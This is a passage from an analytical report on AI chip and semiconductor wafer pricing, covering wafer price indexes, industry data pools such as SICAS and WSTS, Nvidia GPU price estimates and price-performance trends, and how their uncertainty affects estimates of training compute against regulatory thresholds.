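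For example, suppose customers buy 100 Taiwanese wafers at $1,000 each in the first quarter. In the second quarter they buy 60 at the same price and 40 from a new Chinese supplier at $800. Spending falls to $92,000, and the 100 wafers are equivalent to 60 + 40 × 0.915 = 96.6 Taiwanese ones. Each equivalent wafer therefore costs about $952, so the new index falls by 4.8%. A matched-model index shows no change, because the only wafer on sale in both quarters still costs $1,000.

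From 2004 to 2010, the new index fell by 11.4% a year and the matched-model index by 10.5%. Slides from a 2017 presentation by Flamm, which credit a 2016 version of the paper, show the new index falling from 100 in 2004 to 48.67 in 2010. Based on the published figures, with 2004 also set to 100, the new index was 48.5 in 2010 and the matched-model index was 51.4.

Chinese foundries might instead have improved as they gained experience. Their early discounts would then partly reflect worse wafers, and the new index would fall too fast. Byrne, Kovak and Michaels checked yield data and interviewed people in the industry, and concluded that this was very unlikely to explain the pattern. They also show that, under reasonable assumptions, the true index would lie between the two they calculated if quality did improve. The two differ by about 6% after six years. An outsider's guess at utilisation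 can change a compute estimate by a factor of three, so the choice between the two indexes would rarely matter for a threshold.

An analyst using the new index has to wait for the price gap between foundries to settle before measuring quality. The economists suggest that statistical agencies keep publishing the standard index and revise it years later. A regulator checking a new AI model would have only the unrevised figures.

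### Why the data could not show what happened after 2012

Whether chips keep getting cheaper depends on two things, which Flamm combines in an identity:

cost per transistor = (processing cost per area of working silicon) × (silicon area per transistor)

For decades each new technology node halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of wafer rose only slowly. The cost of a transistor fell by about 21% a year when a new node arrived every three years, and by almost 30% a year when one arrived every two years. If the cost per area doubled at each node, transistors would not get cheaper.

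Larger wafers helped to hold down the cost per area. According to estimates from the market research firm IC Insights, discussed in EEJournal's *Costs for Sub-20nm Wafers put Another Nail in Moore's Law's Coffin* (2018), foundry revenue per wafer more than doubled between the 0.13-micron and 90 nm nodes, when foundries moved from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so the price per area stayed about the same. The industry had planned to move to 450 mm wafers around the 22 nm node, but according to Flamm it had not done so by 2020. Later increases in the price of a wafer were therefore not offset by a larger wafer area.

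The wafer index was falling more slowly by the end of the survey data. In Flamm's version, it fell by 16.1% in 2005, 8.5% in 2009 and 8.1% in 2010. According to his slides, transistor prices were roughly flat for chip designers from around 2010 to 2012, at about the 30 nm node.

The survey data can't test the designers' account. The smallest line width in the sample, 45 nm, made up only 3% of wafers in 2010, and a slower decline up to 2010 is compatible with either a temporary pause or a permanent stop. The later GSA announcements add little because median prices rose in late 2010 and fell in late 2011, and a median for all 300 mm wafers doesn't hold the technology constant. Flamm finds that foundry, memory and Intel processor prices all began to fall markedly more slowly, which is good evidence that the old rate of decline had ended but does not show that the cost of a transistor stopped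 falling after 2012.

### Paid reports and modelled costs

Market research firms now supply much of the information on wafers, but they often estimate costs instead of collecting prices. TechInsights' *Market Model* (2025) gives production costs per wafer, by wafer size and node, for four foundries and 17 companies that both design and make chips. In June 2025 TechInsights changed its source for electricity and gas prices and recalculated its figures back to 2020. This changed its estimates of many companies' past costs, especially for 2022, but not the prices customers had paid for wafers. TechInsights uses the profit margins of public companies only to indicate whether the prices charged to customers were rising or falling.

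TrendForce's *2H25 Global Foundry* (2025) is a seven-page report for paying members. Its free summary describes rising spot prices for some power-related chips and less pressure on foundries to cut prices, but gives no amounts.

Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Monthly Intelligence Report, April 2026* (2026) gives percentage price changes for 200 mm wafers at individual foundries, based partly on "channel checks", or inquiries among companies in the supply chain. It reports that TSMC raised these prices by 3% to 5% for small customers in the first quarter of 2026 and left them unchanged for big ones. Counterpoint tracks prices, whereas TechInsights gives costs, but readers can't check Counterpoint's figures against contracts or convert them into dollars. The figures also don't apply directly to the leading AI chips, which foundries make on 300 mm wafers. They do show that a foundry may change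 its prices for some customers and not others, so an average could be a poor guide to what Nvidia pays.

### What TSMC publishes

TSMC reports revenue, gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs), total wafer shipments and the share of wafer revenue from each node. It does not publish wafer prices or shipment numbers for individual nodes, or what any customer pays.

According to TSMC's quarterly report of January 2026, the company had revenue of $122.42 billion in 2025 and shipped 15.022 million wafers, counted as 300 mm equivalents. That is about $8,150 per wafer, up from about $6,980 in 2024. The revenue includes packaging and other services, so the average for wafers alone is lower. Epoch AI's figures for 3 nm and 5 nm wafer revenue, combined with those nodes' shares of wafer revenue in TSMC's report, imply an average of roughly $7,000 for wafers alone.

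The average covers very different products. TSMC (2026) reports 534 customers and 12,682 products in 2025, with nodes of 7 nm and below bringing in 74% of wafer revenue, up from 69% the year before. Some of the rise in the average may therefore come from the move to newer nodes.

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC had revenue of $46.72 billion and a gross margin of 66.4%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026), and shipped 4.476 million wafers, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). Revenue per wafer was about $10,400, 29% more than a year earlier. Production cost per wafer, calculated from the gross margin, rose by about 7%, from roughly $3,280 to $3,510. Even a perfect estimate of TSMC's costs would have missed most of the increase in what its customers paid. These figures are not detailed enough to separate the effect of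 higher prices for the same wafers from that of the move to newer nodes, including the 2 nm node, which grew from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8% in the third.

To estimate the number of wafers at a node, an analyst has to assume a price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* does this for AI chip components, dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by a fixed price per wafer. TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. That is about 400,000 wafers at Epoch AI's median price of $20,000, 470,000 at $17,000, and 365,000 at $22,000.

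Epoch AI checked its wafer counts against those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the two differed by 4% to 13% in each quarter of 2025. Epoch AI suggests that its use of a fixed price may be one reason, because the true average price varies with the mix of customers, contract terms and versions of the 3 nm process. Dividing TSMC's 3 nm revenue by SemiAnalysis's counts gives about $20,800 to $22,700 per wafer. This range is also an estimate, because SemiAnalysis's counts are estimates.

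## Factory-capacity and chip-sales reports after the largest firms withdrew

TSMC reports its total wafer shipments but not how many wafers it makes at each node. Until early 2012, a voluntary industry scheme collected capacity figures of this kind from most of the world's chip factories. A separate scheme still collects chip sales figures. Both are data pools, in which companies send confidential figures to a neutral collector and get back the totals. A pool that collects both revenue and units can give an average price. If its members sold 10 million chips of one type for $1 billion, the average price was $100.

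Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS) pooled data on factory capacity. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a non-profit organisation that chip companies founded in 1986, pools data on chip sales. Neither could compel a company to take part.

### How a pool keeps secrets

Each WSTS member enters its unit sales and revenue into an online form every month, according to WSTS's (2026) presentation for prospective members. A data-collection agent in the member's region checks the figures and makes them anonymous. A worldwide agent then adds up the regions and prepares the report. WSTS's *Information Management* states that the organisation never receives any single member's revenue. For October 2026, members had until 13 November to submit their data, and WSTS scheduled the report for 1 December.

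As with a price index, a total that covers too few companies can reveal one company's figures, and a pool that collects both revenue and units can reveal a member's average price. Suppose company A sells 80 million chips for $8 billion and company B, the only other seller, sells 20 million for $1 billion. By subtracting its own figures from the totals, each company can calculate the other's average price, which is $100 for A and $50 for B.

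WSTS runs special surveys at members' request only if at least three members take part and none has more than 60% of any segment, according to its *Market Statistics*. In its regular reports, WSTS has also hidden individual companies' figures by merging categories. In 2004 it combined programmable logic (chips that customers configure after buying them) with standard-cell logic. Xilinx and Altera, which held more than 90% of the programmable market, had raised concerns, according to EE Times' *SIA committed to data programs, says chief*. The merged category is less useful for measuring prices because its average mixes two kinds of chip.

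### SICAS without TSMC and UMC

SICAS measured how many wafers factories could start each week and what share of that capacity was in use. Both can affect the price of computing, since a foundry with idle machines has a reason to offer discounts, and capacity at the newest nodes limits the supply of AI chips.

TSMC stopped taking part in the survey in 2011, as did United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), the second-largest foundry, and Nanya, a Taiwanese memory maker. A TSMC spokeswoman said in *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* that the company regarded detailed capacity figures, such as those by node, as trade secrets. UMC left after TSMC did. Its spokesman said UMC would have been the only Taiwanese foundry left in the survey, so the results would have reflected "a data pool of one".

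Bill McClean, president of IC Insights, estimated that SICAS covered 88% of the world's chip-making capacity when publication began in the 1990s, 70% just before the Taiwanese companies left and 57% afterwards. Coverage therefore fell more before these departures (18 percentage points) than because of them (13 points). McClean did not explain the earlier loss.

The last report, for the fourth quarter of 2011, put capacity at 2.04 million wafers a week and the share in use at 86.2%, down from 92.9% a year earlier. Factories therefore started about 1.76 million wafers a week. Some of the fall in use may have come from the change in membership, because the average falls when companies with busier factories leave, even if no factory changes its output. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) warned that the departures had made most comparisons with earlier quarters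 invalid.

SICAS's executive committee decided to end the programme. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US trade group that distributed the reports, said it wanted to fill the gap. TSMC and UMC continued to publish monthly sales and some figures on overall factory use, so investors could still follow each company. But outsiders no longer had a count of capacity by type of technology that used the same definitions for every company.

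### WSTS without Intel and AMD

AMD left WSTS in late 2011, and Intel had followed by February 2012. EE Times' *Intel, AMD pull out of WSTS* reports that Intel accounted for more than 80% of microprocessor sales and that WSTS claimed to represent over 75% of the global chip market. McClean estimated that the two companies together had about 90% of microprocessor sales and said that the microprocessor figures would be "pure guessing" without them.

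Neither company gave a detailed reason. Intel's spokesman said WSTS was no longer a fit, and AMD's spokesman said only that the company had decided not to renew. Some analysts told the Wall Street Journal that the data were no longer useful to Intel once AMD, its only serious competitor in PC processors, had left. While both companies were members, each could subtract its own sales from the total and learn roughly what the other had sold. After AMD left, Intel would have got back little more than its own figures and an estimate for AMD. Other readers of the data could estimate AMD's sales from its public accounts, subtract them from the total and get close to Intel's.

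Cost is unlikely to explain the withdrawals. EE Times calculated that AMD, with $6.57 billion in revenue, would have paid $1,700 a year. The top fee in 2026 is $26,000, for companies with more than $10 billion in chip revenue.

The SIA's president, Brian Toohey, hoped that WSTS could change its categories again to make the two companies comfortable, and McClean suggested merging two or three categories to get at least Intel back. One veteran analyst, Mike Cowan, thought WSTS might no longer be a reliable source of monthly sales data after the departures. The organisation survived, but Intel and AMD are not members in 2026. Toohey pointed out at the time that microprocessors made up only 15% of the sales in the reports. Many other categories had enough sellers for the totals to remain useful.

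### Who reports in 2026

WSTS had 62 members in early 2012 and has 50 now. The table compares WSTS's March 2026 list, *Member Companies*, with the nine largest chip sellers of 2024 according to the market research firm Gartner (2025).

| Company | Chip revenue, 2024 | Market share | WSTS member in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $76.7 billion | 11.7% | No |
| Samsung | $65.7 billion | 10.0% | Yes |
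| Intel | $49.8 billion | 7.6% | No |
| SK Hynix | $44.2 billion | 6.7% | Yes |
| Qualcomm | $33.0 billion | 5.0% | No |
| Broadcom | $27.8 billion | 4.2% | No |
| Micron | $27.6 billion | 4.2% | Yes |
| AMD | $24.1 billion | 3.7% | No |
| Apple | $20.5 billion | 3.1% | No |

The six non-members had 35.3% of the market, so the companies that report to WSTS had at most about 65%. That is not far above SICAS's final coverage of 57%, though SICAS measured capacity rather than sales. All three members in the table are big memory makers. Nvidia and AMD, the main sellers of GPUs for AI, don't report. The share of sales missing from WSTS has probably grown since 2024, because Nvidia accounted for more than 35% of the industry's growth in 2025, according to Gartner (2026).

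WSTS still publishes whole-market figures by adding what it calls non-participant estimates. Its 2026 publication calendar marks "expected relevant NPE publication days" for Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia. NPE almost certainly stands for non-participant estimate. Each company has about four such days a year, which suggests that WSTS relies on their quarterly results. These give revenue for broad lines of business, so to produce a monthly figure for one type of chip, WSTS would have to divide that revenue between months and products. It would also need another source for the number of chips sold.

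If WSTS estimates Nvidia's unit sales by assuming a price, dividing revenue by units to get a GPU price only gives back the assumption. The figures are more informative about memory, because the companies that make most of it report their own sales.

### What is free and what is not

Members get all the reports, a principle WSTS's *Membership* sums up as "who contributes may benefit". The main report, the Blue Book, gives monthly worldwide sales for 205 product categories by revenue and 241 by units. Foundries can't be ordinary members because they don't sell chips under their own names, but they can subscribe.

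Other organisations can subscribe through a trade association in their region, such as the SIA in the Americas. A typical package includes the Blue Book and its history since 1991, according to WSTS's *Subscription*. Members receive new monthly reports about three days before subscribers do. WSTS's terms forbid direct subscribers from sharing its data outside their own organisation, so a researcher who relies on the Blue Book can't attach the figures for a critic to check.

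A free file, available without a login, gives monthly chip revenue for four world regions going back four decades. As of late 2026, it ran through September. It has no product categories or unit sales, so readers can't calculate even an average price from it.

WSTS also publishes summaries of its forecasts. In August 2026 WSTS (2026) expected the memory market to grow by 302% that year, to about four times its 2025 size. With that growth, the average price would more than triple if the number of chips sold rose by 20%, but only double if the number sold doubled. Someone with unit sales data could tell these cases apart, at least after the fact.

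Public bodies also use commercial data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies on databases from TechInsights and SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chip factories, for its study of the chip landscape. SEMI's database, the *World Fab Forecast*, has more than 1,000 records of individual factories, with their capacity, product type, technology node and wafer size. It includes factories of TSMC and UMC, the two foundries that left SICAS. A single edition cost $3,650 for SEMI members and $5,400 for others, according to the price list in SEMI's *Popular Reports*.

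These prices are low for a government but high for a journalist or student who wants to check one number. The SICAS reports were available through the SIA's website. A study based on commercial databases can be free to read while its source data are under licence. Its results can also change when the supplier revises its estimates, as TechInsights did with its wafer costs in 2025.

### Did consolidation cause this?

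In slides from November 2017, Flamm wrote that semiconductor measurement had improved in the late 1990s and early 2000s but was now getting worse. He thought the deterioration of private data was "probably related to industry consolidation". He also described US public data as "non-existent", which is an overstatement, since BLS still published its broad semiconductor index.

Flamm counted four companies still investing in leading-edge factories: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. A new factory cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which few companies could afford. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm project in 2018, leaving three.

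Losing members can damage a data pool because its totals start to reveal individual companies' figures. UMC described this problem when it left SICAS, and agencies like BLS have disclosure rules to prevent it. A large member's departure also makes the pool less useful to the remaining members, which can lead others to leave, as UMC did after TSMC and Intel did after AMD.

This does not explain why TSMC and AMD left first, or why they did so in 2011. TSMC's share of foundry sales rose only slightly, from 47.1% in 2010 to 48.8% in 2011, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor Foundry Market Grew Just 5.1 Percent in 2011*. In microprocessors, concentration was falling on at least one measure. IC Insights' *Qualcomm and Samsung Pass AMD in MPU Ranking* (2013), which counts the processors in mobile phones, puts Intel's share at 68.6% in 2010 and 65.3% in 2012, and AMD's at 9.6% and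 6.4%. Their combined share fell from 78% to 72% over the period in which both left WSTS.

WSTS also lost coverage because companies outside it grew. When Intel left, Semico Research's *Intel Leaves WSTS* noted that Qualcomm, Broadcom, Apple and Altera did not report to it either. Together with Intel and AMD, these companies accounted for more than 25% of world chip revenue, and Semico expected that share to increase. All six except Altera are among the non-members in the table. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Apple, like Nvidia, design chips and have others make them. Their growth made chip design less concentrated among the old leaders, while manufacturing became more concentrated.

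Flamm's explanation could also work through private contracts. A few sellers and a few very large buyers can negotiate prices that neither side publishes, which makes posted price lists less informative. Byrne and colleagues suspected that this explained Intel's static price lists, but Flamm's comparison with retail prices found no sign of it. Price statistics are still possible when contracts are private. The wafer survey collected the prices that more than 100 buyers paid, even though a few foundries made most of the wafers.

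### The case of memory chips

Having few producers does not by itself stop prices from being published. By 2011 Samsung, Hynix and Micron had between 80% and 90% of global sales of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, according to Flamm's 2018 paper. Yet the Bank of Korea publishes export and producer price indexes for DRAM and for flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. Samsung and Hynix are Korean, so Korean DRAM prices are largely the prices of two firms. Two firms would be too few for a special survey under WSTS's limits.

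Price data is easier to publish for memory than for processors because DRAM is a fairly standard product. Buyers can often switch between makers, so competitors probably know roughly what the others charge, and an index reveals little to them. The number of producers has little to do with it. By contrast, Intel's processors had fewer close substitutes, and Nvidia's AI chips differ from their rivals in both hardware and software.

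In Flamm's figures, the Korean export price of DRAM fell by about 38% a year from early 2005 to late 2011, then rose by about 2% a year until late 2016. The producer price index for DRAM similarly fell by about 31% a year in the first period and 1% in the second. Without these indexes, an analyst who assumed that memory prices kept falling at the old rate would have been badly wrong after 2011.

The indexes also have problems. From late 2011 to late 2016, the Bank of Korea's export index for flash fell by 12.7% a year and its producer index by 5.8%, for total falls of 49% and 26%. Flamm describes the Korean indexes as poorly documented and believes they use fixed weights updated every five years, which would make them slow to reflect a shift between products. The Bank of Japan has published a combined memory index since 2000 and updates its weights every year. It fell by 13.6% a year over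 the same period, but it probably mixes DRAM with a growing share of flash.

The memory-chip market gives some support to Flamm's argument about private data. For 1974 to 1999, he could use a DRAM price index built from quarterly average prices that the consulting firm Dataquest had collected for each chip size. In 2018 he wrote that these data were no longer available. Most Japanese and European DRAM makers left the business over the same decades, but he does not say whether that is why Dataquest's series ended.

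Microprocessors fit a simple link between market concentration and missing data even less well. BLS kept publishing its microprocessor index until 2015, even though Intel had dominated the market for years.

Consolidation is a good explanation of why these sources were fragile, since SICAS could have lost one member and carried on if there had been ten large foundries. The companies' own decisions better explain when the sources failed. TSMC said it withdrew to keep its technology secret, and AMD and Intel left at about the same time with little explanation. Flamm notes that the last official edition of the industry's shared technology roadmap, which had coordinated new nodes since the 1990s, came out in 2012, and that Intel and others reportedly withdrew from the roadmap around then. Cooperation among chip companies was weakening in several places at once, and none of the companies has said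 publicly whether these decisions were connected.

Statistical offices in Korea and Japan chose to keep publishing memory prices in a market with very few sellers, while the US agency withdrew its processor index and kept only a broad one. Neither approach would give an outsider the price of AI chips today, because the Asian indexes cover memory and WSTS has to estimate the sales of Nvidia, the largest seller.

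## Purchase prices of AI chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, posts no prices for its data-centre GPUs, whereas Intel posted prices for its processors. Nvidia's last flagship AI product with a list price may have been the DGX A100, an eight-GPU server launched in 2020 at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU, according to Epoch AI. Server makers now quote prices on request, and the largest customers negotiate privately. Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres, and until recently outside customers could only rent these chips.

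Speed and power consumption are much easier to find than prices because makers advertise them. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists the peak speed and peak power of more than 120 AI processors, including Google's and Amazon's, using data from research papers, the trade press and company benchmarks. An outsider estimating training compute can therefore look up a chip's peak speed, but has to estimate what the developer paid for it.

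### What sellers and analysts disclose

Some resellers advertise prices for complete servers. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* describes a series that tracks the daily median of these prices. At its launch, the median for a new server with eight H100 GPUs was $324,438, or $40,555 per GPU. The median for the newer B300 was $68,035 per GPU, and individual sellers asked between about $400,000 and $682,000 for a B300 server. The series doesn't include sale prices or adjust for differences in memory, storage or other parts.

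Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion. That is an average of $25,000 each, though both numbers look rounded. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would put the average nearer $30,000.

The table collects the public evidence on Hopper prices. Epoch AI compiled all of it except the two reseller prices, which come from Hashrate Index.

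| Evidence | Dollars per GPU | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' estimates, March 2024 | 25,000–40,000 | Chip or server, unclear which |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2024 | 20,000–23,000 | Chip |
| Nvidia's total sales to October 2025 | about 25,000 | Average revenue per chip |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | about 23,700 | Complete server, largest cloud companies |
| Reseller's asking price | 22,375 | Board with eight chips, no server |
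| Resellers' median asking price | 40,555 | Complete new server |

Price figures differ in large part because they apply to different buyers. SemiAnalysis estimates that the largest cloud companies pay $190,000 for a complete H100 server, while the median reseller asks 1.7 times as much. The companies that train the largest models probably pay closer to the lower price.

A difference of this size can decide whether a run crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer says that it spent $1 billion on H100s and used them all for 90 days on one model, at a utilisation of 0.35. At $40,000 per chip, it has 25,000 chips and the run uses about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At $20,000, it has 50,000 chips and the run uses about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. The run would exactly meet the threshold at about $26,900 per chip. Epoch AI's price range for 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000, so the best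 available estimate doesn't show whether the run crossed the threshold.

Prices for individual newer chips are harder to determine because Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper, in racks of 72 GPUs. Estimates for a rack of the GB200 version run from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, and Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for a rack of the later GB300. These prices include networking equipment, which Nvidia reports as separate revenue. After allowing for it, Epoch AI uses a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200 chip and $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300.

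Another approach starts from the production cost, as in the wafer calculation for the B200, and adds a profit margin. If a chip costs c to make and the seller's gross margin is m, the price is

p = c / (1 − m)

With a cost of $6,400 and a margin between 75% and 80%, a B200 would sell for $25,600 to $32,000, which is below most reported prices. Epoch AI trusts this method less for Nvidia because the margin on a particular chip isn't public. It uses the method for Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) because it has little other evidence of their prices. Google buys TPUs from Broadcom, which handles much of the design and manufacturing, and Epoch AI assumes Broadcom earns a margin of about 60%. This gives a median price of $12,000 for the seventh-generation TPU. Outside estimates for the same chip range from $8,000 to $13,000.

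### Launch prices in a public dataset

Epoch AI also publishes a free dataset of more than 180 AI processors. It takes specifications from makers' data sheets and release prices from news coverage and hardware price archives, and leaves a cell empty where it finds no figure. Anyone can download the file and check an entry, which is not true of the commercial wafer and chip-sales databases.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts part of this dataset. It divides each GPU's peak speed by its launch price in 2024 dollars. It includes only GPUs that developers used to train major AI models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. It leaves out TPUs, and the prices don't include electricity, cooling or buildings.

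The chart adjusts for inflation using the US Consumer Price Index, which tracks what households pay for goods and services in general. Our World in Data debated this choice. A price index for AI goods would be better, but none exists. The consumer index at least shows what else the money could have bought.

Inflation matters little for checking a threshold as long as the chip price is in the same year's dollars as the reported training budget, which is in the dollars of its own year. Launch prices are a bigger concern because the chart never updates them. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 sold for $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. An analyst who applied the 2023 price to a 2025 purchase would estimate 13% too few chips.

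### The trend since 2023

A launch price also gives no weight to how many chips people bought. Epoch AI addresses this in a newer analysis of 24 chips, which combines its price estimates with its estimates of quarterly sales. For each quarter it calculates

V = Σ(Tᵢ × nᵢ) / Σ(pᵢ × nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of chips of type i sold, pᵢ is the price of one and Tᵢ is its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip processes. An H100 that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second, or about 6 × 10^11 per dollar at a price of $26,000.

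Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, V rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI estimates growth of 49% a year by fitting an exponential trend to the 12 quarters, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, the growth rate is 45%. Calculated from only the first and last quarters, growth is about 40% a year.

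Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers moved from Hopper to Blackwell chips. Almost all of the improvement came from newer chips replacing older ones, since Epoch AI gives every chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for the whole period. The H100's performance per dollar rose by about 8% a year, partly because of general inflation. A matched-model index built from the same data would therefore show very slow progress, for the same reason that the official microprocessor index did when Intel stopped cutting prices.

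The confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty, because resampling captures how far the quarters scatter around the trend but not errors that shift several quarters at once, such as a wrong price for the GB300. Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their suppliers, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. On this basis, Google's sixth-generation TPU gave about 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in late 2025, and Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times. An average across all buyers is therefore a poor guide to what Google could train for a given sum.

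The new estimate is close to the rate Pilz and colleagues use, a doubling every two years. That is 41% a year, which is within Epoch AI's interval. The two-year doubling matches the result of a 2023 study of machine-learning GPUs by Hobbhahn and co-authors, who also found that chips built to handle shorter, less precise numbers improved price-performance by up to another factor of ten.

### Which speed to count

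A 32-bit number is more precise than a 16-bit one but takes a chip longer to process. AI developers have moved towards shorter formats because training still works with less precise numbers. Our World in Data compares chips by their 32-bit speed so that old and new ones are measured on the same basis, and warns that modern training is usually faster than its figures suggest.

Nvidia's data sheets show how much faster. The table gives peak speeds in trillions of FLOP/s.

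| Chip | Launched | 32-bit speed | 16-bit speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 2 |
| V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | 8 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 15 |

From the P100 to the V100, 32-bit speed rose by about 1.5 times and 16-bit speed by about 6 times. If both chips had cost $10,000, the price of a trillion FLOP/s would have fallen from $943 to $637 (32%) at 32-bit precision and from $472 to $80 (83%) at 16-bit precision. The 16-bit gain was larger because of the V100's tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of low-precision numbers quickly.

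Progress has been steadier within a single number format. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the 16-bit speed of AI chips has grown by 36% a year and 32-bit speed has followed a similar trend. Rahman treats tensor cores and new number formats as sources of additional gains.

Economists could not agree on how to measure the quality of Intel processors because buyers want different things from them. The choice is simpler for a compute threshold, because only the chip's speed in the number format the developer used matters. An outsider who took the H100's 32-bit speed from the chart for a run that used 16-bit numbers would underestimate the compute by a factor of about 15, a larger error than any of the price disagreements above would cause.

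TPP avoids part of this problem. On most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so the product of the two stays the same whichever format the analyst picks. The format matters again when the analyst divides TPP by the number of bits to get FLOP/s. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 8.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice as much with 8-bit numbers.

The GB300 is an exception. It costs about 16% more than the GB200, but Epoch AI gives it 1.3 times the performance per dollar. Together, these figures would make the GB300 about 1.5 times as fast, which matches its advantage with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, the two chips have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the major AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for training.

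For a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers, the GB300's performance per dollar is therefore about 1.55 times the H100's, not 2.33 times, and slightly below the GB200's 1.76. Recalculating the last quarter of 2025 this way lowers the average chip sold from about 2.3 times the H100's figure to 1.9, and lowers growth between the first and last quarters from 40% to 31% a year. The GB300 also has more memory, which speeds up many real tasks but isn't reflected in measures of peak speed.

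### What a disputed trend does to a threshold

A compute threshold stays fixed while the cost of reaching it falls. How fast it falls determines which developers a threshold will apply to in later years. The estimates for Intel processors from 2009 to 2013, 8.8% and 42% a year, show how far apart careful estimates can be. If a training run costs $100 million today and prices fall at a yearly rate g, its cost after t years is

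C = $100 million × (1 − g)^t

A rise in performance per dollar must first be converted into a fall in price. A 49% rise means the same computing costs 1 − 1/1.49, or about 33%, less. The table applies both Intel estimates and Epoch AI's trend with its confidence interval.

| Yearly fall in price | Source of the rate | Cost after five years | Years until the run costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
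| 8.8% | Sawyer and So | $63 million | 25 |
| 26% | Epoch AI, low end | $21 million | 7.5 |
| 33% | Epoch AI, central | $14 million | 5.8 |
| 40% | Epoch AI, high end | $8 million | 4.5 |
| 42% | Byrne and colleagues | $6.6 million | 4.2 |

A company with $10 million to spend would have to wait a generation at the slowest rate and about four years at the fastest. A legislator who sets a threshold high enough to spare small developers would need to raise it soon at the fastest rate but could leave it alone at the slowest. The estimates specific to AI chips are closer to the fastest rate, and even the slowest of them implies a tenfold fall within eight years.

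Electricity, buildings and engineers' salaries don't get cheaper as fast as chips, so the total cost of a run would fall more slowly than the table suggests. Better use of the chips would make it fall faster.

An analyst who has to update a five-year-old chip price faces the same spread. For a current run, a rough current price is better, because a twofold error in it is much smaller than the nearly tenfold gap between the slowest and fastest trends.

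### Counting chips from revenue

Nvidia's accounts offer a different kind of check because they show how much customers spent in total. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. An estimate of the number of GPUs sold is

N = R × (1 − w) / p

where R is data-centre revenue, w is the share that comes from networking and p is the average price of a GPU.

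Nvidia has made networking's share of its data-centre revenue harder to find. Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reports $60 billion from data-centre computing and $15 billion from networking in the quarter to April 2026, which makes networking 20% of the total. Computing revenue had grown by 77% in a year and networking revenue had nearly tripled, so networking's share a year earlier was only about 13%. In the same results, Nvidia (2026) announced that it would divide data-centre revenue by type of customer instead of into computing and networking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives the October quarter on the new basis, with $60.1 billion from the largest cloud and internet companies and $47.5 billion from everyone else.

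The average price is also uncertain. Most chips sold in 2026 were probably GB300s, which Epoch AI prices at $38,000 to $49,000. But nearly $20 billion of the October quarter's revenue came from Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and Nvidia has not published a price per chip for it. Average prices of $40,000 and $50,000 are both plausible.

| Networking share | Revenue left for computing | GPUs at $40,000 | GPUs at $50,000 |
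|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $91.5 billion | 2.29 million | 1.83 million |
| 20% | $86.1 billion | 2.15 million | 1.72 million |
| 25% | $80.7 billion | 2.02 million | 1.61 million |

These counts are probably a little high, because the computing revenue includes separately sold processors, some server parts, software and cloud services. Epoch AI assumes that software and cloud services make up 1% to 5% of that revenue.

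Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025, so its sales estimates can't directly confirm the October 2026 figure. Dividing its estimate of spending on each Nvidia chip by the middle of that chip's price range gives about 1.0 million GPUs for the third quarter of 2025 and 1.2 million for the fourth. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was about $51 billion. With the same 20% deduction, the formula gives 1.02 million GPUs at $40,000 and 820,000 at $50,000. The result at the lower price is close to Epoch AI's, which is reasonable because many customers were still buying the cheaper GB200 and H100. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because Epoch AI also divides Nvidia's revenue by an assumed price.

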